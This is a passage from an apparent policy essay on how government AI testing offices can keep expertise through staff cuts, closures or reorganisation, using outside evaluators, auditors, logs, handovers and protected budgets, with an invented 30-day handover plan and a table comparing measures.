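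Universities and libraries last longer than most government offices, and their staff can keep working on a subject regardless of who is in power. Princeton's copy of the Office of Technology Assessment's reports has been available for three decades. Universities are less suited to keeping secrets, though, and the graduate student who understands an old test may leave as quickly as a government employee.

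Campaign groups can quickly republish material that the government takes down. By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed the weapons-testing office's annual reports from its website, and a month later *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was ending public reports. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that defends the office, has put the reports and the lists of programs under review on its own site, which may now be the easiest place for an official to look up an old finding. The copies contain only what the office had already published, and a campaign group could choose to save only the documents that support its case.

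Nonprofit evaluators such as METR can preserve skills as well as documents. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, made this argument for IDA and similar centers in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, calling their expert contractors highly valuable. But IDA's experience shows the danger of funding an outside evaluator from the same budget as the government office it backs up. If one order can end both, the evaluator gives little protection. An evaluator funded by several governments, foundations or other clients is a better backup.

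Private auditors could also hold this knowledge. Under Obernolte and Trahan's draft, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire an auditor certified by the US institute, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, also addresses audits. Several firms would then employ people who know how to examine advanced models, and the institute could recruit from them. But the auditors would depend for business on the companies they audit, which can weaken their judgment, as it has in accounting.

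AI companies know more about their own models than any institute does. In September 2026 Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and ABC News reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. If companies do more of the testing, the knowledge will exist, but officials will have to trust what the companies tell them. The government needs enough testers of its own to tell when a company's answer is wrong.

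### An illustration: 30 days to hand over a test

The following handover is invented, and no institute is known to use it. An evaluator who runs an institute's tests of AI hacking gives 30 days' notice. The institute has already chosen a successor, who has basic skills but has never run these tests alone.

| Days | What they do | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The evaluator lists everything that only she can do or explain. Her manager picks the five most important items. | A map of what the office could lose |
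| 4–8 | She adds missing reasons to the decision log and records every test she has abandoned. | Reasons and known mistakes |
| 9–13 | The successor repeats an old test using only the files. The evaluator watches and corrects the files wherever the successor gets stuck. | Steps that seemed too obvious to write down |
| 14–17 | The evaluator secretly breaks the setup in three ways. The successor has to work out why the scores fell. | Some of the judgment needed for odd results |
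| 18–23 | The successor tests a new model and explains her conclusions. | Practice on a case without a known answer |
| 24–27 | They call each company and agency contact together. | Introductions |
| 28–30 | They transfer accounts and keys. A third colleague repeats one test without help. | Access, and a check that the files work |

Days 14 to 17 are the least familiar part and probably the most useful. If the evaluator cuts off one of the model's tools after ten seconds, the model will fail many tasks for a reason unrelated to its ability. The successor sees what those failures look like while someone who knows the cause is still there. Doctors and pilots train on simulated emergencies for the same reason.

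If the evaluator spends 60 hours on all this, the successor 80 and the third colleague 15, the total is 155 hours, or $18,600 at $120 an hour. The institute would have had to spend some of that time training the successor anyway.

If the evaluator has only one afternoon, she should make the introductions first, because contacts are the hardest thing to recover later. Then she should write down her doubts about any results that colleagues are about to rely on. How much else is preserved will depend on how good the logs already were.

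### Which measures survive which shocks?

The next table lists the measures from cheapest to most expensive. The order is a judgment based on staff time and salaries, since nobody has compared these measures in an AI office.

| Measure | Cost | Shocks it can survive | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of decisions and failed tests | Minutes per entry | New name, new reporting line, most staff cuts | Nobody reads them, or the office closes and no successor takes them |
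| Staggered terms | Almost none | Ordinary departures, part of a cut aimed at new hires | A long hiring freeze |
| Ways back for former staff | Low, and only when the office uses them | Staff cut, closure | New employers' interests, or a hostile government |
| Planned handovers | About a month's pay per departure | Ordinary departures, new reporting line | Sudden dismissal |
| Published methods and open-source software | Moderate: review, upkeep and support | All five, for anything the office can publish | Secrecy, or nobody maintains the software |
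| Career deputy and evaluators | Several salaries every year | Loss of a director, new reporting line | A cut that includes their posts |
| Outside evaluators and foreign institutes | Contracts, travel and joint tests | Staff cut, closure | Dependence on the same budget, or a ban on sharing |
| A law and a protected budget | $10 million to $100 million a year in the 2026 proposals | Closure, loss of formal duties | An administration that keeps the office but removes its staff |

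An office that is only renamed needs little beyond a page listing its old names. Losing funding is the hardest change to prepare for, because testers need computing power to stay in practice, and that costs money. The best protection is an outside partner with separate funding and its own reasons to keep running the tests.
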